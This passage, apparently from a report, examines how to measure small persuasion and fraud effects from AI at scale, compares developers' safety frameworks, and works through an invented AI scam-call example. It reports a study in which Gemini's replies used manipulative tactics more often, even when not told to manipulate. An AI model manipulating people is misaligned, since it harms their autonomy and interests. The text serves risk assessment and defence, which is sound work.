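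Simulated voters can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not.

A simulation measures how one model responds to another, though its result is presented as the change in probability. It leaves out exposure and real stakes. Running it a million times would shrink the standard error to almost nothing, but it would still estimate the wrong quantity. Simulations are better suited to inexpensive early work, such as choosing which prompts to try on people.

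### Making small effects easier to detect

Evaluators can detect smaller effects without recruiting more people if they know what participants thought beforehand. If earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with later ones, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variance. The number of people per group needed to detect a one-point effect would then fall from 40,000 to 14,400.

The covert persuasion experiment made its estimate more precise by measuring each participant's attitude to basic income up to six times before the treatment began, and by forming its groups from sets of people with similar attitudes and habits. Comparing only the final answers would have given a standard error of up to about 0.04 standard deviations. The actual standard error was 0.018, which might have taken nearly five times as many people to reach without these steps.

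This made the small effect on the attitude scale, 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be significant in the planned one-sided test. Among the same people, the effect on a yes-or-no version of one question was not significant, because reducing five possible answers to two loses information. Earlier measurements also help little in studies of fraud, because so few people have recently paid a fraudster that past payments hardly help to predict who will pay next.

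Pooling studies also makes smaller effects detectable. Nine experiments as precise as the covert one could together detect an effect of about 1.3 points on the yes-or-no question. Detecting an effect of 0.3 points would take about 160. The studies would need to use similar methods, and researchers would have to publish disappointing results as well as striking ones. Google DeepMind has released its materials, so other groups could run the same tests on other models. But a pooled average can hide differences between countries as large as those in Google DeepMind's study.

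Tests of persuasion should also record what people do, since changes in opinion have not predicted changes in behaviour well. Harmful acts are rare, so one compromise is to measure an earlier, more common step. For example, detecting a doubling in the share of people who pay a scammer, from 0.1% to 0.2%, takes about 24,000 people per group. If 10% reply to the scam message and AI doubles that share, about 200 per group are enough. But payments would probably rise less than replies, since better-written scams also draw replies from more cautious people, who are less likely to pay.

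The largest gain would come from studying the people most at risk. In the earlier example, a message that works on only 5% of people had an average effect of half a percentage point. Detecting that effect in an evenly split outcome takes 160,000 people per group. If the sample included only the susceptible 5%, the effect would be ten points, and detecting it would take 400 people per group.

Those are also the people an experiment could hurt most. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, and they leave studying the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work. Kowal and colleagues say nobody can ethically test on humans whether a chatbot persuades people to support terrorism. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

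Researchers can study some threats through harmless imitations. The government impersonation experiment with 644 older adults copied a real scam without taking anyone's money. Researchers still have to decide how much distress is acceptable, whether people with cognitive impairment can properly consent, and how to explain the deception afterwards without humiliating anyone.

For extremism, researchers can safely test whether AI can persuade people away from fringe beliefs. A review of nine trials, cited in the covert persuasion study, found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. So chatbots can influence at least some people with firmly held fringe beliefs. Researchers don't know whether chatbots could push such people further towards violence as easily as they talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and no ethical experiment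 can settle the question.

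## How risk assessments should count small effects

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe what would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. If a harm comes from effects too small to measure beforehand, the decision to release the model depends heavily on which harms the developer has chosen to count.

A framework can have a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do, such as change people's minds in conversation, or a severity trigger, which depends on how bad the outcome would be. It can also use the expected total harm from the harm equation, in which case a tiny effect on enough people could meet the threshold. None of the main frameworks relies on expected total harm alone for persuasion or fraud, though Google DeepMind's includes it as part of its test.

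### What the current frameworks count

OpenAI used to have a capability trigger for persuasion. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from "low" to "critical". Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium". But Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" mainly because of how persuasive people thought its messages were, and such opinions rarely match how much a message changes minds.

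The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and instead deals with it through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

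Fraud would meet some of the criteria. An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, so an ordinary scam could qualify if AI made it cheap enough to try on everyone. The severity criterion would be harder to meet. The Consumer Federation of America's high estimate of what online scams and crime cost Americans is $148 billion a year, so AI would have to more than double that to add $200 billion in one year. A changed election result has no obvious place in the definition, because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars.

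OpenAI already counts scale when it assesses cybersecurity risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and OpenAI lists a larger volume of existing kinds of attack as one of the dangers. The company could write a similar threshold for a model that automates a scam from the first call to the payment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework because of hacking ability and the containment of its own models, not because of persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applies the existing framework to a new model.

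Persuasion has returned in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, with no mention of fraud. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but for manipulation it gives no estimates and has no risk tiers. It considers monitoring after release a better defence against influence operations than tests before release. That is reasonable given how little such tests can detect, but it leaves nothing to stop a release over manipulation.

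The same document's example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". If 500,000 people each lost $2,000 to scam calls, the losses would total $1 billion, but a company could reasonably call that 500,000 incidents. A person who used an AI to defraud people also has no clear place in the four categories, although the same AI committing theft on its own initiative would count as a loss of control.

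Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so this is a marginal effect. The harm equation estimates this "expected harm".

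But the model must also change beliefs and behaviour "substantially". A scam caller that fools one person in 10,000 would fail that test on the most natural reading, however many people it called. Google DeepMind considers the size of a deployment and the history of similar incidents when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but only for models that have already reached a capability level. It considers the risk from other models acceptable. For biological and some other risks, it has added a lower level that covers significant but less than severe harm. It has not yet added one for manipulation, and it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

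Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research, but none for persuasion or fraud. Anthropic uses the policy for catastrophic risks such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic says it updates its usage policy and automatic filters as it learns how people use its models. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for legal purposes, does include harmful manipulation in a system of capability tiers.

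The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to judgement. Companies that sign it agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They also agree to apply safeguards throughout the model's life, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Harmful manipulation is among the systemic risks they must consider. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harm that can spread at scale, so a small effect on many people could count. But each company proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk, and OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to satisfy the code, has none for manipulation.

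The Shanghai AI Laboratory does set a threshold for persuasion. In the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it placed most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, because they shifted opinions effectively. It also tested fraud by groups of AI agents but gave no rating, explaining that it couldn't assess this risk from a model's capability alone. Most other fraud risks can't be assessed that way either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no release threshold because it is a review of scientific evidence.

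| Framework | Trigger for persuasion or fraud | Could a small effect at scale set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severity, with no set level for manipulation | Unlikely, if each victim is a separate incident |
| Google DeepMind | Capability and expected harm together | Only if "substantially" can describe the total effect |
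| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | None | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Capability tiers for manipulation | Unlikely, if the tiers ignore scale |
| EU code of practice | Unacceptable systemic risk | Yes, if the company judges the total unacceptable |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Size of the change in opinion | No |

### Estimating the total harm

An assessor could instead estimate the harm directly by writing down a threat model, putting a range on each factor in the harm equation, and reporting both a best estimate and an upper bound for the total. The assessor would then subtract the harm that attackers could do with existing tools. After release, the company would revise the estimate as usage data, outside audits and incident reports came in.

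Parts of this method already exist, such as the cost comparison by Chen and colleagues. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that combine a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards into an overall judgement, and it aims to have outsiders review them. A similar report on fraud could include a figure for expected losses.

The existing tools against which a model is compared now include other companies' models. Suppose fraudsters can switch freely between ten equally capable models. Withdrawing any one of them would prevent almost no fraud, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the ten together caused large losses. An assessor should therefore report two comparisons, one with a world without generative AI and one with the models already available.

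Companies already take competitors into account. For example, if a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

### Automated scam calls under both methods

One example is a voice model that can phone people, pretend to be their bank, and persuade them to move their savings to a "safe" account. All the inputs below are invented.

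A developer using a capability test might recruit 2,000 volunteers for a harmless imitation of the scam. Half get a call from the AI and half from a trained person with the same script. The developer has decided that the model fails if the share of people who comply is at least five percentage points higher with the AI than with the human caller.

Suppose the AI and the human would each persuade one person in 10,000 to pay. There is about an 82% chance that nobody in either group pays. In that case, the developer can truthfully report that the AI is no more persuasive than a person, that neither persuaded anyone, and that the model has passed.

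The expected-harm method starts with how fraudsters would use the model over a year:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calls attempted | 1 billion | 330 million to 3 billion |
| Calls that lead to a conversation | 5% | 2.5% to 10% |
| Conversations that end in a payment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss per victim | $10,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 |

The best estimates give 50 million conversations, 5,000 victims and losses of $50 million.

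If every factor were at the top of its range, losses would be $3 billion, but that combination is very unlikely. A simulation would put the total between $5.6 million and $440 million nine times in ten, assuming that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, has a 90% chance of lying within its range, and doesn't depend on the others. The average would be about $120 million, more than twice the best estimate, because the total becomes very large when several factors are high at once. Multiplying the best guesses therefore underestimates the expected harm.

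Fraudsters made scam calls before AI, so some of these losses would have happened anyway. Suppose a conversation costs $2 with a human caller and ten cents with the AI. The average conversation brings in $1, so human callers would lose money by phoning everyone. They would phone only the two million most promising people, of whom one in 4,000 pays, so 500 victims would lose $5 million in total. The marginal harm of the AI is then $45 million on the best estimates, even though it is exactly as persuasive as the human callers.

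By the rule of three, the capability test could not have ruled out a payment rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 50 million conversations would produce 150,000 victims and $1.5 billion in losses.

The developer could still reasonably release the model, since a voice model has many honest uses and $45 million is far below the severity levels in the frameworks. The estimate is more useful for choosing safeguards. Suppose checking the identity of customers who want to make thousands of calls a day costs $2 million a year and blocks a fifth of the scam calls. On the best estimate, this would prevent $9 million of marginal losses, or $4.5 million if half the blocked fraudsters moved to another model, and the checks would be worth their cost in either case. If total losses were at the bottom of the range, the checks would prevent only about $1 million and would not be worth it on these grounds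 alone.

### Objections to counting expected harm

This reasoning doesn't imply that all advertising is harmful, even though advertising also moves a small share of a huge audience. The equation multiplies by the harm per act, and buying a different toothpaste does little or no harm. A scam call may therefore do much more total harm than an honest advert with the same conversion rate.

The objection has more force in politics, where people disagree about which acts are harmful. King distinguishes persuasion that uses facts to help people choose in their own interest from manipulation that exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Most campaign messages fall between the two. An assessor can defensibly count voters whom a message tricked about an election's date as harmed, but not everyone whom a chatbot persuaded to change sides. When an accurate but one-sided attack puts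 people off voting, the equation gives the number of people affected, but someone still has to judge whether each case is a harm.

Another objection is that multiplying tiny, uncertain numbers can justify almost any conclusion, but this applies more to a small chance of a single disaster than to a small rate of harm across many conversations. With enough imagined victims, even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster looks worth preventing, and nobody can check a tiny probability of something that has never happened. By contrast, if one in 10,000 conversations leads to a payment, 50 million conversations would produce about 5,000 victims, and luck would rarely change that number by more than 150. Investigators can count the victims and correct the estimate within months.

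Assessors can also compare the estimated total with known losses. The $3 billion worst case would be about a seventh of all internet crime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. Victims under-report fraud, but an estimate several times larger than the FBI's total should make an assessor suspect the inputs.

The critics are right that an upper bound rises when the assessor knows less. An assessor who knows almost nothing about scam calls will use wide ranges and get a high figure. That gives a developer a reason to collect better data, but it is also why nobody should quote the upper bound without the best estimate. OpenAI already accepts that it may overestimate other risks. As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

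There is a good argument for keeping fraud out of the catastrophic-risk frameworks. Some people would argue that thousands of separate losses are not a catastrophe, and that consumer protection agencies should deal with them. OpenAI deliberately set its severity bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and a team that has to prevent an engineered pandemic shouldn't spend half its time on fake delivery texts.

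That argument is weaker as a reason not to estimate the losses at all. A consumer agency usually learns about a scam when victims complain, and it can't see which model the fraudster used. The developer can act earlier, at least for models it runs itself. It could sensibly assess fraud separately, with dedicated staff and safeguards, and send the results to the agencies and banks. Elections fit consumer protection less well, because nobody can refund a lost vote and a wrongly decided election may be impossible to repeat.

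The most practical objection is that developers can't observe reach. A company that runs a voice model can count the calls that customers make through its service, but it may not know who answered, and it almost never knows who paid. If it has released the model for anyone to download, it can't see even the number of calls. But other organisations can measure much of what the developer can't:

| Factor | Who could measure it |
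|---|---|
| People targeted | The developer, for models it runs; phone companies |
| Share exposed | Phone companies, from which calls people answer and for how long |
| Change in probability | Banks, from payments that customers report as fraud; researchers, from harmless imitations |
| Harm per act | Banks and police |

Bank data on the payment rate would improve this estimate most, although the developer's data on the number of scam calls would be easiest to collect. Knowing the payment rate to within a factor of two would lower the upper figure from $440 million to about $255 million. Knowing the number of calls to within a factor of 1.5 would instead lower it to about $340 million.

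Sharing these data would raise privacy problems. Phone and payment records are sensitive, and a company that monitors every conversation for fraud will also read many innocent ones. Totals would often be enough. A bank could report how many customers lost money to callers posing as a bank, and how much they lost, without naming anyone.

### Matching defences to the threat model

Debunking and labelling suit the mass deception model. A fabricated video has to reach many people and circulate long enough to change what they believe, so journalists and fact-checkers have time to answer it. Labels and records of origin can also help viewers recognise a fake. OpenAI is on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets technical standards for recording where media came from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

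These measures do much less against small effects. Only the victim hears a scam call, and the money may be gone within the hour, before anyone could publish a correction. Fact-checkers also can't correct a message that is literally true. Labels don't reliably weaken a message either, since the chatbot in the tuition experiment was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning fits the mass deception model, since people can respond to a false belief that is spreading in public. It fits fraud less well, because each victim loses money quickly even though the total may build up slowly, and the public can't respond to a campaign it hasn't noticed.

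A defence against small effects has to reduce one of the factors in the harm equation. Contact limits reduce the number of people targeted. Platform monitoring can reduce exposure by finding and closing the accounts that send the messages. Payment delays lower the chance that a conversation ends in a loss, because they give victims time to talk to someone before the money leaves their account.

Because the factors multiply, partial defences can work well together. Suppose a one-day delay on large payments to new recipients stops 40% of scam payments, and limits on bulk calling stop half the calls. Losses in the example would fall from $50 million to $30 million with the delay alone, and to $15 million with both.

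Real fraudsters would adapt. If they could make only half as many calls, they would drop the least promising targets first, so losses would fall by less than half. They might also spread their calls over many accounts, or invent a reason for the victim to wait a day and say nothing. Someone therefore has to keep measuring losses after a defence is introduced.

Contact limits are nearly useless against a concentrated attack, because a fraudster who writes to 1,000 finance clerks contacts no more people than many small businesses do. A company can protect itself better by requiring a second person to approve large transfers or by phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

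Elections have no equivalent of a payment delay, since people who didn't vote can't do so once the polls close. Limits on bulk texting would reduce the number of voters an attacker could reach. Election officials could send accurate voting information to the people who received a false message, if phone companies or platforms could identify them. Auditors can test a chatbot whose owner favours one candidate by asking it the same questions about both candidates and comparing the answers.

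Defences against small effects also impose a small burden on many people. If a bank delays a million payments by a day to stop 100 frauds of $10,000 each, it saves its customers $1 million, or $1 per delayed payment. The delay is worthwhile only if it costs the average customer less than $1. Delaying only large payments to new recipients would leave most customers unaffected and still stop many of the frauds.
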